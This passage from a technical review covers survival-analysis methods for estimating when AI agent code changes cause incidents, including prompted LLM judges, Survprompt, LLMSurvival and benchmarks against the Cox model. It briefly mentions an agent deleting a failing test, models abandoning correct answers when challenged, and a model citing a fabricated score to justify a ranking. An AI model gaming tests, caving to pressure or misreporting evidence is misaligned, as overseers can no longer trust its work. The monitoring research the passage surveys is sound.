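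The tests also don't cover raw embeddings. Kim and colleagues excluded datasets with at least as many inputs as training records, which would rule out a few hundred actions with 3,072 numbers each. The company would first have to compress the embeddings or choose inputs by hand. The study grouped its results by the number of records rather than events, so a dataset of 10,000 actions would count as large even with only 100 harms.

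For large tables, a frozen tabular model with a trained survival head seems to work better than the pretrained model alone. In the intensive-care study, Pham and colleagues predicted deaths among 58,329 patients in one dataset and 66,719 in another. The best MTLR heads had C-indices of 0.856 and 0.797, the best pretrained models without a new head had 0.802 and 0.749, and DeepSurv, trained from scratch, had 0.844 and 0.784.

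## Language models prompted for hazard or survival curves

The models in the previous sections learn from records of past outcomes. A company that has just deployed its agent has no such records, but it can describe a code change to a language model and ask how likely an incident is by various dates. Researchers often call a language model used this way a *judge*. The judge is *zero-shot* if it gets no training or worked examples for the task.

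### Four ways to ask

The company can ask the judge for the probability of no incident by each of several dates, the hazard in each period, or a quantile, such as the day by which 5% of similar changes would have caused an incident. It can also show the judge two changes and ask which will cause harm first.

Suppose the judge reads a new checkout feature and gives hazards of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for four periods:

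| Days | Hazard | No harm by the end of the period | Harm in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 2.00% |
| 8–30 | 0.03 | 0.951 | 2.94% |
| 31–60 | 0.02 | 0.932 | 1.90% |
| 61–90 | 0.01 | 0.922 | 0.93% |

The probability of 90 days without harm is $0.98\times0.97\times0.98\times0.99$, or 0.922, so the total risk is 7.8%. Adding the hazards gives 8%, which is close only because the hazards are small. Hazards ten times as large would add up to 80%, but the total risk would be 60%. Having software do the multiplication is safer than asking the judge to do it.

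Any hazards between 0 and 1 produce a valid curve, which is the main advantage of this format. But rounding errors accumulate. If the true weekly hazard is 0.4% and the judge rounds it up to 1%, the estimated risk over 12 weeks rises from 4.7% to 11.4%. The prompt must also make clear that each hazard covers its whole period. In the table, the second period has the highest hazard, but the risk per day is more than twice as high in the first week.

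Survival probabilities are easier to explain, but for rare harms they are close to 1. Risks of 0.6% and 1.4% both round to a survival probability of 0.99. Asking for the probability of harm as a percentage with one decimal keeps the two risks distinct.

Quantiles suit events that happen to nearly everyone. A doctor can estimate a cancer patient's median survival, but most code changes never cause an incident, so their median time to harm may not exist. The company would have to ask about a low quantile instead. On the curve above, 5% of similar changes would have caused harm by day 31, and the 10% quantile falls after the horizon.

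A pairwise comparison requires no numbers from the judge, but it gives only a ranking, which can depend on how the question is worded. Asking "Which will cause harm first?" favours changes that fail quickly, even if a slower change has the higher 90-day risk. A company with a 90-day policy should ask which change is more likely to cause harm within 90 days.

### Coherence checks

The answers to different questions about the same change should fit together. The company can check this immediately, without waiting for outcomes:

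1. The survival curve starts at 1 and never rises. The risk by day 30 cannot exceed the risk by day 90.
2. The probability of harm and the probability of no harm by the same date add up to 1.
3. Hazards and survival probabilities agree. A judge that gives the four hazards above should also give a 90-day survival probability of about 0.92.
4. The 30-day risk is the same whether the list of dates ends at 90 days or at a year.
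5. If 30 days pass without harm and nothing else is learned, the risk for the next 60 days is $1-0.98\times0.99$, or 3.0%.
6. Pairwise answers match the curves and stay the same when the two changes swap places in the prompt.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests forecasts against several rules of this kind. One rule is that an event cannot be more likely than another event it implies. This covers the first check, because an incident by day 30 is also an incident by day 90.

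Judges often fail such checks when each question goes into a separate conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three language models for probabilities of related future events, testing three rules with ten scenarios each. In separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4, and Qwen 2.5 also improved. The published example of nested events concerns a film's review score, not a deadline, so this is only indirect evidence about survival curves.

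*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a more favourable result, that most of its models handled nested prediction markets correctly. The company can reduce the problem by asking for the whole curve in one prompt. But the judge can then match each answer to its earlier ones, so a curve that never rises is weak evidence that its answers would be consistent across separate prompts. Checks 3 and 4 are more demanding if the company runs them in separate conversations.

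The fifth check requires the judge to update its estimate. Filbry and colleagues found that models without a reasoning mode updated probabilities badly, even when the prompt contained everything needed for the calculation. Recent models with reasoning switched on came close to the exact answer in simple problems.

Suppose separate prompts give a risk of 10% by day 30 and 7% by day 90. Replacing both with their average, 8.5%, makes the curve valid but implies no risk between those dates. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that such numerical repairs can improve one forecast at the expense of another, and argues for using the evidence and reasoning behind each. One answer may account for a traffic peak that the other omits. Showing the judge both answers and their reasons could let it correct the one that is wrong.

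A judge can pass every check and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that gave every change the same Kaplan-Meier curve would pass the first five checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which tested forecasts about the stock market, found that models differed more in coherence than in accuracy.

### Survprompt: zero-shot curves for cancer patients

The most direct test of prompted survival curves comes from cancer medicine. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw et al., September 2026) introduced Survprompt, a method that turns a patient's record into a short description and prompts a language model for survival probabilities. The prompt calls for an explanation followed by 21 points on the survival curve, one for every half-year from 0 to 10 years. The researchers also tried prompting for the median survival time in days, but their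 main results use the curve.

The researchers compared nine OpenAI models on validation data and chose GPT-5.6-Sol. Their test patients had lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer and came from two cohorts. MSK-CHORD is a public dataset with 5,010 test patients, and time zero was when the tumour was sequenced. Providence is a private dataset from an American hospital network with 18,208 test patients, and time zero was when the first systemic treatment began. The researchers mainly compared GPT-5.6-Sol with a random survival forest, trained separately for each cancer type and cohort on four times as many patients.

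The primary measure was the average error in predicted survival time, in years. For patients who were still alive when their records ended, the researchers used pseudo-observations in place of the unknown time of death. The table gives the errors that the paper states in its text:

| Cancer type and cohort | Survprompt | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 |
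| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 | 4.32 |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 |

These are good results for a model with no training on either cohort, but the prostate result is weaker evidence. About 65% of those patients were alive at the end of their records, so most of the "actual" survival times were estimates. The comparison is also between errors in opposite directions, since the forest overestimated survival in this group and Survprompt underestimated it.

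Survprompt ranked patients less accurately than the forest did for every cancer type in both cohorts. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its C-index was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest. For lung cancer, it was 0.72 compared with 0.76 in MSK-CHORD, and 0.71 compared with 0.75 in Providence. The forest also had the better integrated Brier score in all ten comparisons, although the differences in Providence were small.

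Survprompt's average predicted survival curves were close to the observed ones for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence. After that, it increasingly underestimated survival for nearly all cancer types. A harm evaluator with the same fault would give reasonable risk estimates for the first weeks but overestimate the risk at the end of the horizon.

The paper's discussion describes Survprompt as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence, but its results section and table of p-values show that Survprompt failed the D-calibration test for every cancer type in both cohorts. The highest p-value was 0.01, for breast cancer in MSK-CHORD, and the other nine were below 0.001. The forest passed in six of the ten groups. Large samples make this test strict, but the forest passed it for all five cancer types in MSK-CHORD on the same patients.

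The discussion section also reports a lower time error for Survprompt than for the forest for breast cancer in Providence, but the results section reports the opposite. This discrepancy matters little because more than half of those patients were still alive after 20 years. The researchers capped the estimated times of death and describe the resulting error as a lower bound.

Repeating the same prompts changed the predictions little. Over three runs on MSK-CHORD, a patient's predicted survival time typically varied by 0.23 years, and no C-index varied by more than 0.006. A company could therefore prompt the model once per change, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

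The researchers also gave the model only part of each lung cancer patient's record. In MSK-CHORD, stage and progression alone gave a C-index of 0.70, compared with 0.72 from the full record. With only the pathology results, Survprompt scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while a forest trained on the same inputs scored 0.58. Doctors have long published survival rates by stage, so the language model probably learned them in training. The forest can learn from local patients how the other inputs relate to survival.

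Censoring does not directly affect a zero-shot answer, because the prompt contains no observation times. It can still affect the statistics in the model's training data. Cancer researchers usually correct for censoring before they publish survival rates, but public reports of AI incidents mostly describe harms, without the number of similar actions that caused none. If the company adds past changes to the prompt as examples, it should write "no incident in 20 days of monitoring" instead of "harmless", to avoid reintroducing the bias from counting unfinished records as harmless.

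### LLMSurvival: learning from pairs

A language model can also learn from censored records if the task is to compare two cases. In *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (May 2026), Wei, Dong and colleagues used a method called LLMSurvival to fine-tune two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which of two patients would have the event first.

The training pairs are the comparable pairs of the C-index, so a censored change can only be the safer one in a pair. Among the eight changes in the first section, change B was censored on day 20, so it forms only one pair, with change A, which had an incident on day 12. Change E was censored on day 51, so it forms three pairs, with A, C and D.

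The number of pairs grows quickly, so the researchers sampled at most 30 longer-surviving patients for each event. In the intensive-care data, this reduced about 6 million possible pairs to 46,052. In the fracture data, 95.7% of the sampled longer-surviving patients were censored. A classifier that dropped censored records would lose many of these patients.

The model scores each new patient by comparing them with the same 50 *anchors*, which are patients drawn once from the training data. The score is the share of anchors that the model rates as safer than the new patient. If the company's judge rated a new change as riskier than 42 of 50 past changes, the change would score 0.84. This score ranks the change against past changes and is not its probability of harm, which could be only a few per cent if harm is rare.

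The researchers predicted death in intensive care for 9,928 patients, of whom 2,213 died, and bone fractures for 11,522 older patients, of whom 859 had one. The table gives C-indices on the test data. The clinical scores are SAPS-II for intensive care and FRAX for fractures. Cox-nnet is another neural version of the Cox model.

| Model | Death in intensive care | Fracture |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSurvival (Qwen) | 0.784 | 0.741 |
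| LLMSurvival (Llama) | 0.776 | 0.742 |
| Cox-nnet | 0.770 | 0.684 |
| DeepSurv | 0.766 | 0.730 |
| Cox model | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression trained on pairs | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| Clinical score | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| DeepHit | 0.730 | 0.729 |

For fractures, LLMSurvival clearly beat the clinical score but led the Cox model by only 0.005. Its lead over the Cox model was larger in intensive care, though the 95% intervals overlap (0.761 to 0.807 for Qwen and 0.726 to 0.779 for the Cox model). The logistic regression used the same pairs and anchors without a language model. Its lower score in intensive care suggests that the language model contributed something beyond the pairwise method, but for fractures the logistic regression did almost as well as LLMSurvival. The comparison did not include a random survival forest. All models received the same short list of structured inputs, so the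 study does not test whether a language model gains from reading free text.

Swapping the order of the two patients or using different anchors made almost no difference to the C-index. Individual scores were less stable. Over 100 sets of anchors, a score's standard deviation was on average 14% of its mean, so a score of 0.50 would typically vary by about 0.07. Drawing 50 anchors at random would produce roughly that much variation. Every patient is compared with the same anchors, so the choice of anchors affects the ranking less than the scores, but it would still affect which scores cross a fixed threshold. With 50 anchors there are also only 51 possible scores, so many changes would have the same score.

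LLMSurvival has the same weaknesses as the C-index. It learns to rank patients, not to estimate probabilities, and the paper reports no calibration. It gives each patient one score for all horizons, as a Cox model does. The choice of pairs also assumes no dependent censoring. In the intensive-care data, patients who left the unit alive count as censored, although doctors discharge patients because they are recovering. A patient discharged on day 2 never appears as the safer patient in a pair with one who died on day 5. The test uses pairs chosen the same way, so it cannot show what the model failed to learn from the missing pairs.

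The researchers also asked the models, before fine-tuning, to explain why one patient would die first. In one published example, Llama justified its answer by citing an admission score of 8 for that patient, but the score in the prompt was 0. A company should not treat a fluent explanation as evidence that the ranking is right.

### Teaching a language model to reproduce a Cox model

Another way around missing labels is to let a survival model fill them in. In June 2026, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space* (2026), used a Cox model as a *teacher* and a language model as its *student*, a method called distillation. It has four steps:

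1. Fit a Cox model to half of the patients.
2. Compute its predicted one-year risk for each of them.
3. Write each patient's data as a list that ends with "Risk:", and fine-tune the language model to complete it with the teacher's number, such as 0.2374.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model for the risk of the other half.

The student was a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It produces one probability for one horizon, not a curve, although the same method could teach it several. Calibration error in the table is how far the slope relating predicted to observed risk is from 1. For example, an error of 0.07 corresponds to predicting 10.7% where 10% of patients had the event. The figures are averages over repeated random splits.

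| Dataset | C-index, Cox | C-index, student | Calibration error, Cox | Calibration error, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (WHAS500) | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
| Breast cancer (GBSG2) | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| HIV (ACTG320) | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.153 | 0.181 |

The student came close to its teacher on all three datasets, with differences in C-index no larger than the variation between splits. But in the heart attack data, the student moved patients who died down the ranking more often than up, by 21 percentage points. On the HIV data, where only 8.3% of patients had an event, its calibration error varied much more between splits than the teacher's.

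Only the teacher, a Cox model, has to handle censored records. It learns from them and then predicts a one-year risk for every patient, including those who left observation after a week, so the student has a complete set of labels. The student also learns the errors in those labels. If the company used the Cox model of checkout and invoicing changes from the earlier section as a teacher, the student would learn a 30-day risk of 9% for invoicing changes, when the true risk is zero.

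Kuo and colleagues describe the Cox model as the upper limit on their student model's performance. They suggest that a text-based model could work better across hospitals that record different variables, but they have not tested this. The labels reflect only the teacher's inputs, so even a student that reads the full code change cannot learn from them to notice faults that those inputs leave out. For example, if the inputs don't record that the agent deleted a failing test, the student cannot learn from the labels that this is dangerous.

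### Recalibrating a judge on observed outcomes

Once the company has some outcomes, it can correct a judge's curves without retraining the judge. None of the three medical studies did this, but the simplest correction takes one line of arithmetic. For each past change, convert the judge's survival probability at the end of the record into a cumulative hazard, $H=-\ln S$. Then compare the sum with the number of harms:

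$$c=\frac{\text{observed harms}}{\sum_i H(t_i\mid x_i)},\qquad S_{\text{new}}(t\mid x)=S(t\mid x)^c.$$

This correction handles right-censoring because it counts each record only until it ended, at $t_i$, again provided there is no dependent censoring. The formula follows from the likelihood. If the true hazards are $c$ times the judge's, the log-likelihood of $d$ harms is, up to a constant, $d\ln c-c\sum_i H(t_i\mid x_i)$, which is largest at $c=d/\sum_i H(t_i\mid x_i)$. The corrected cumulative hazards add up to the observed number of harms, as those of a Cox model do automatically.

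Suppose the judge's cumulative hazards for 400 past changes add up to 40, but only 16 changes caused incidents. Then $c$ is 16/40, or 0.4, and the 90-day survival probability of the checkout feature rises from 0.922 to $0.922^{0.4}$, or 0.968. Its risk falls from 7.8% to 3.2%, so a policy of blocking changes above 5% would allow the feature. With 16 incidents, a 95% interval for $c$ runs from about 0.2 to 0.6, which gives a risk between 1.6% and 4.7%.

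A single constant $c$ cannot correct errors in timing. A judge with Survprompt's fault would need little correction in the early periods and a lower constant in the later ones. The company could estimate $c$ separately for each period, but with 16 harms over four periods, each estimate would rest on about four harms.

The judge may also exaggerate the differences between changes, for example by predicting risks of 1% and 40% when the true risks are 3% and 12%. The company can correct this by fitting a Cox model whose only input is the logarithm of the judge's 90-day cumulative hazard. A coefficient below 1 shrinks the differences, and the Breslow baseline gives the timing from the company's own records. The same approach can turn LLMSurvival's scores into survival curves. With more data, the company could use the isotonic method of Jain and colleagues.

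A single constant leaves the judge's ranking unchanged at every horizon. The Cox correction ranks changes at all horizons by the judge's 90-day risk, as long as the coefficient is positive. If that ranking is no better than chance, the coefficient will be near zero and every change will get nearly the same curve. Separate constants for each period can reorder two changes only if their predicted risk is spread differently over time. To check the result, the company can group later changes by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with its Kaplan-Meier estimate, as Kuo and colleagues did with their patients. It should repeat the whole procedure whenever it changes the prompt or the judge's model.

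### What carries over to AI actions

A search of research papers found no judge that gives a hazard or survival curve for harm from an AI action, although one may exist. The closest studies ask for a single probability or fit a curve to observed runs. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent rates its chance of completing its task from 0 to 100 at every step. *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts whether an agent will break a safety rule in its next few steps, but it uses a Markov chain, a model of how runs move between states. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated their survival curves from the steps at which agents took the small reward.

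The weak ranking in the Survprompt study is the finding most likely to apply to AI actions. A zero-shot judge may be able to estimate how often a broad class of cases goes wrong without being able to tell which of two cases in one company's records is riskier. A model trained on the company's own data should outperform the judge once those data include enough harms. Code may be an exception, because a judge can sometimes find the fault by reading the change, whereas a patient's description does not include the date of death. No study has tested whether this exception holds for harms that appear weeks later.

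The accuracy of Survprompt's predicted times is much less likely to carry over to AI actions. That accuracy probably depends on decades of published survival rates for patients of known age, treatment and disease stage. There is no comparable record for AI actions, and a new agent may behave differently from the ones that earlier reports describe. Survprompt's patients also died far more often than code changes cause incidents. Even in the group with the fewest deaths, breast cancer patients in Providence, 16% of the test patients died during follow-up. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a judge can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

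Giving the judge local statistics may improve its estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave panels of language models the results of other AI agents and asked them to estimate how often an agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The estimates had average calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent whose results the panel had seen. A company could similarly put the Kaplan-Meier curve for its past changes in the prompt and ask the judge to adjust the curve for a new change. The error for the strongest agent suggests this would work least well just after the company deploys a more capable agent.

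## Discrimination and calibration compared with the Cox model

Many of the comparisons in the previous sections come from papers that introduced one of the methods compared, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the others. A *neutral* benchmark compares only existing methods. Two large neutral benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether newer methods beat the Cox model, and neither includes data on AI actions.

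### Two neutral benchmarks

Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models in *A large-scale neutral comparison study of survival models on low-dimensional data* and found none significantly better than the Cox model. Their 2024 preprint covered 19 models, and the journal version added two more variants of Cox. They left out DeepSurv and DeepHit because these need intensive tuning and lacked implementations stable enough to run reliably in their software.

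*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, by Dening, Kavak and colleagues, includes both networks and three other neural models. The researchers also varied how they chose each model's *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees in a forest. They tried every combination in a grid and kept the one that scored best on validation data, as measured by the C-index, the integrated Brier score (IBS) or the mean absolute error.

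| | Burk and colleagues | Dening and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 21, no neural networks | 10, five of them neural networks |
| Datasets | 34 | 49 |
| Records per dataset | 137 to 52,422 | 26 to 100,000 |
| Inputs | 2 to 26 | 3 to 15,500 |
| Censored records | 1% to 94% | 0% to 95% |
| Minimum number of events | 100 | none |
| Criteria for hyperparameters | C-index, IBS | C-index, IBS, mean absolute error |

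At least nine datasets appear in both benchmarks, so their results are not fully independent.

### How strong the evidence for Cox is

Burk and colleagues ranked the models on each dataset and compared their average ranks. For IBS, only the fast oblique forest of Jaeger and colleagues and CoxBoost, which builds a Cox score in many small steps, ranked above Cox. For the C-index, the top group included both boosted and classical models.

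A finding that a model is not significantly better than the Cox model does not show that the two are equally good, because the test could easily miss a small but consistent advantage. With 17 models that produce survival curves, 34 datasets and a correction for multiple comparisons, a model's average rank must be about 3.6 places better than the Cox model's to count as significantly better. The Cox model also rarely ranked first on individual datasets.

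The Cox model no longer led on datasets that failed a test of proportional hazards, where two kinds of forest ranked best for IBS and boosted models ranked best for the C-index. Boosted models also ranked higher on datasets with at least 1,000 records, while Cox and CoxBoost led on smaller ones. These two findings overlap because the test can detect smaller departures from proportional hazards in larger datasets.

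Failed runs complicate the results for forests. When a model ran out of time or memory, the researchers gave it the Kaplan-Meier curve's score. According to the preprint's error table, the oblique forest failed in every run on two of the largest datasets, and in 60% of runs on another when its hyperparameters were chosen by IBS. In these three datasets, 79% to 94% of records are censored. Burk and colleagues found that forests ranked considerably better on datasets with less censoring, and the substituted scores may partly explain this.

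### Small and large datasets

In the benchmark by Dening and colleagues, DeepHit placed near last on datasets with fewer than 5,000 records and first on larger ones. DeepSurv and XGBoost consistently beat linear Cox models on large datasets. Random survival forests best balanced ranking, calibration and robustness, but they scaled poorly to very large datasets. A *regularised* Cox model, which penalises large coefficients, was a sound default on small and mid-sized data.

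DeepHit's first place calls for some caution. Only nine of the 49 datasets have 5,000 records or more, and a method that failed on one of them automatically received the worst rank there. Ranks also don't show how far ahead a model was. On data from 52,422 hard drives, regularised Cox had a C-index 6.4% higher than a boosted model's and DeepSurv had one 7.4% higher, so DeepSurv led Cox by only about 1%. Cox took 7 minutes, DeepSurv 2.25 hours and the boosted model 65 hours.

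A large dataset doesn't guarantee good results from a neural network either. *FinSurvival* (2025) provides 16 prediction tasks from finance with hundreds of thousands of records each. Dening and colleagues report that deep models did particularly poorly on these tasks, which *FinSurvival* attributes to difficulties with tuning.

DeepHit's IBS also worsened by 0.026 for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of inputs. Regularised Cox models and forests remained reliable even with more inputs than records. A company that uses embeddings of 3,072 numbers and has only a few thousand past actions would be close to having more inputs than records.

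Stronger regularisation may help a neural network in such cases. Dening and colleagues tested *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, on a dataset with 295 records and 4,912 inputs. With half the units switched off, DeepHit's C-index rose from 0.653 to 0.725. The standard deviation between test folds was about 0.08, so one dataset is not enough to establish the size of the gain.

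The two benchmarks agree more than they appear to about the effect of dataset size. Dening and colleagues attribute the view that Cox remains competitive to narrow evaluation, but they still recommend a regularised Cox model for small and mid-sized datasets. Burk and colleagues found that more flexible models improved relative to Cox as datasets grew.

### What drives the scores

Dening and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences on each score. Unexplained differences between datasets accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the C-index, while the method, the criterion for choosing hyperparameters and the measured features of the dataset together accounted for 23%. The same three factors accounted for 70.9% of the variance in calibration error and 52.6% in IBS.

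The researchers conclude that discrimination is largely a property of the data. Their claim that calibration is a property of the model goes too far, because the 70.9% also includes the effects of the number of records, the number of inputs, the length of follow-up and the share of censored records, none of which depends on the model.

The C-index result suggests that a company whose harm evaluator ranks actions badly would probably gain more from recording better inputs, such as whether the agent deleted a failing test, than from replacing a Cox model with DeepHit.

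### Choosing hyperparameters by IBS

The selection criterion made a large difference to the neural networks. The table shows the estimated effect of choosing hyperparameters by IBS instead of the C-index. In the last two columns, negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Change in C-index | Change in IBS | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised Cox | −0.009 | −0.002 | −15% |
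| Random survival forest | 0.000 | −0.001 | −4% |
| DeepSurv | +0.009 | −0.020 | −27% |
| DeepHit | −0.001 | −0.032 | −53% |

Both neural networks gave much better probabilities with little or no loss in ranking accuracy. For the Cox model and the forest, the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether IBS and calibration improved or worsened.

DeepHit's hyperparameter grid may partly explain its large gain. The grid offered two weights for the likelihood in the pycox formula, 0.2 and 1. The ranking term distorts DeepHit's probabilities, and a weight of 1 removes it. But choosing by the C-index favors removing the term only if that also improves the ranking.

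Neither criterion produced reliable predictions of when the event would happen. With hyperparameters chosen by IBS, DeepSurv had a lower mean absolute error than the Kaplan-Meier curve on only 16% of datasets, compared with 85% for the forest. Choosing hyperparameters by mean absolute error raised this to 55% for DeepSurv and 89% for the forest. A company that wants to predict dates of harm should therefore choose hyperparameters for that purpose, but a policy based on 90-day risk doesn't need such dates.

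### Heavy censoring hides poor calibration

The evidence is less clear on calibration than on ranking. In the preprint, forests were among the best models on D-calibration and Cox was among the worst. But forests did poorly on a second measure, which compares observed with predicted hazards. Burk and colleagues regard both measures as experimental.

D-calibration also becomes less informative as censoring increases. Dening and colleagues report how often it rejected three of their models:

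| Model | Datasets with at most 40% censored | Datasets with at least 80% censored |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised Cox | 24.6% | 0% |
| DeepSurv | 27.7% | 0% |
| DeepHit | 33.8% | 13.3% |

The heavily censored group has only nine datasets with five test folds each, so 13.3% is 6 rejections out of 45. These figures alone cannot show whether the models were better calibrated on those datasets or the test missed their calibration errors.

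In *A-calibration*, Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025) point out that D-calibration divides censored records among its bins by assuming that the model is correct, which is the hypothesis being tested. The test should reject a correct model 5% of the time, but in simulations with 1,000 records, 20% of them censored, it did so only 1.7% of the time. It also missed more incorrect models as censoring increased.

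The effect is much stronger when harm is rare. Suppose the company follows 10,000 actions for 90 days. A model gives each a 1% risk of causing harm in that time, but 200 do, twice as many as predicted. All 200 fall in the top bin, where predicted survival is between 0.9 and 1. The test spreads the 9,800 harmless actions over all ten bins. The top bin then holds about 1,091 actions and each of the others about 990, close to the expected 1,000. The p-value is about 0.42, so the model passes.

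Simonsen and Waagepetersen propose a test called A-calibration, which counts only observed events. Let $u$ be the predicted probability of harm by the time an action's record ends, and let $\hat H(u)$ be the share of records with values up to $u$. The expected number of observed harms in bin $I_k$ is

$$E_k=n\int_{I_k}\frac{1-\hat H(u)}{1-u}\,du.$$

The bins cover only the range in which the company can observe harm (0 to 0.01 in the example). The test compares 200 observed harms with about 100 expected ones and clearly rejects the model.

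In breast cancer data with 57% censoring, A-calibration rejected a model that used only the patient's age (average p-value 0.019), while D-calibration did not (average p-value 0.341). But the simulations covered censoring rates only up to 50%. A-calibration also lacks a theoretical justification when follow-up has a fixed limit, as under administrative censoring, although it worked well in simulations of that case.

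The company may not be able to answer its question even with a good test of the whole distribution. Jain and colleagues distinguish the calibration such a test measures from the stronger *threshold calibration*, which requires that 95% of actions with a predicted survival probability of 95% survive. A policy of blocking actions above a 5% risk depends on threshold calibration. The comparison with Kaplan-Meier estimates by risk group, described in the previous section, is a more direct check and would immediately show 2% instead of 1% in the example.

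### Where rare-harm data would fall

If the company has 10,000 past actions, of which 100 caused harm, about 99% of its records are censored, a higher share than in any dataset in either benchmark. The number of records is in the range where DeepHit came first, but the number of harms is close to that of the smallest datasets that Burk and colleagues accepted.

The number of harms is a better guide to the precision of an estimated hazard ratio than the number of actions. Suppose a dataset has 100 harms, and half the actions edit billing code and have twice the hazard of the others. About 67 of the harms would come from the billing edits and 33 from the other actions, and a 95% interval for the hazard ratio would run from about 1.3 to 3.0. The interval would be nearly the same if those 100 harms came from 100,000 actions. With 800 harms, it would run from about 1.7 to 2.3.

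Dening and colleagues list sizes and censoring rates that imply each of their nine large datasets contains roughly 800 events or more, so they did not test DeepHit on a large dataset with only 100 events. At a harm rate of 1%, the company would need about 80,000 actions to reach 800 harms.

The company should therefore start with a regularised Cox model. A forest is a reasonable second candidate, though it handles small risky groups poorly. A neural network becomes more attractive once the company has recorded many hundreds of harms, especially if some kinds of change fail much later than others.

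The company's own data may not be enough to choose between the models. Even with all 100 harms in the test data, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is as large as many of the differences between models.

The benefit of choosing hyperparameters by IBS would also look smaller. At a harm rate of 1%, even the Kaplan-Meier curve has a Brier score of about 0.01, so an improvement of 0.032 is impossible. The Brier skill score would show the benefit more clearly.

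### The four models compared

The last three rows of this table rest mainly on the two benchmarks. "Large" means at least 5,000 records.

| | Cox model | Random survival forest | DeepSurv | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Risk score, turned into a curve with a shared baseline | Average cumulative hazard from many trees | Risk score from a neural network, with a shared baseline | Probability of harm in each time bin |
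| Main assumption | Proportional hazards and a linear score | Similar risk within each leaf | Proportional hazards | Time divided into bins; the original version also assumes that every action eventually has an event |
| Unfinished records | Count among the actions at risk until they end | Count as at risk in splits and leaves until they end | Same as Cox | Enter the likelihood through the probability of no event so far |
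| Ranking | Hard to beat on small data | Good, but no significant lead over Cox | Better than linear Cox on large data | Near last on small data, first on large data |
| Calibration | Unreliable if hazards are not proportional | Good overall, but measures disagree | Better with hyperparameters chosen by IBS | Most often rejected of the three models in the D-calibration table; much better when chosen by IBS |
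| Data needed | About 100 harms may be enough with few inputs or regularisation | Small or mid-sized data; slow on very large data | Large data and careful tuning | Large data, probably with many hundreds of harms, and few inputs |

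## Survival models fitted to the behaviour of AI systems

Neither benchmark in the previous section contains data on AI systems. Researchers have fitted survival models to such data in a few studies, but the events they modelled were all less serious than the company's incidents.

| Behaviour | Clock | Event | Observation ends | Model | Distance from harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question under pressure | Turns | First wrong answer | After turn 8 | Cox, forest, accelerated failure time | Harmful only if someone relies on the answer |
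| Answering one prompt repeatedly | Responses | First response an automatic audit flags as unsafe | At a preset sampling limit | Quantile regression with a calibrated lower bound | Unsafe text, with no known victim |
| Waiting for a larger reward | Steps | Taking the smaller reward | After step 20 | Discrete-time hazard | None, since the rules allow it |
| Writing code that developers merge | Days | Any edit or deletion of a line | When data collection stops | Cox | Most edits are not repairs |
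| The same, counting only corrections | Days | A bug fix, security fix or revert | When data collection stops, or at another kind of edit | Cox and a competing-risks model | Suggests a defect, but not how much damage it did |

### Accelerated failure time models

A Cox model assumes that an action's inputs multiply its hazard. An *accelerated failure time* (AFT) model assumes that they stretch or compress its time to harm:

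$$\log T = \mu(x) + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is usually a linear score, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the spread of the noise. If editing billing code lowers $\mu$ by 0.69, it halves the time to harm at every quantile, an *acceleration factor* of 0.5. For example, if 5% of ordinary changes cause harm by day 40, then 5% of changes to billing code do so by day 20.

The distribution chosen for the noise fixes the shape of the curve. The *Weibull* version has

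$$S(t\mid x)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^k\right],\qquad \lambda=e^{\mu(x)},\quad k=\frac1\sigma,$$

so the hazard rises over time if $k$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the log-normal and log-logistic versions, the hazard can rise first and fall later. Training uses the same likelihood for censored records as the discrete-time models, so it needs no estimate of $G$ but assumes no dependent censoring.

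An AFT model can extend the newly released agent's curve beyond day 45 because the curve's shape is fixed, but the prediction is only as accurate as the assumed shape. The earlier checkout and invoicing changes match the model's assumption of stretched time exactly, since the invoicing curve is the checkout curve stretched 90-fold. The three standard shapes would still fit these changes badly, because they are smooth and eventually fall to zero, while 80% of the changes never cause an incident.

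### Time-to-Inconsistency

Li and colleagues used accelerated failure time (AFT) models, Cox models and a random survival forest to predict when a language model would abandon a correct answer after being challenged. They put 700 questions from 39 subjects to nine language models and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, which had 36,951 turns in all. The challenges followed eight templates, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to expert authority.

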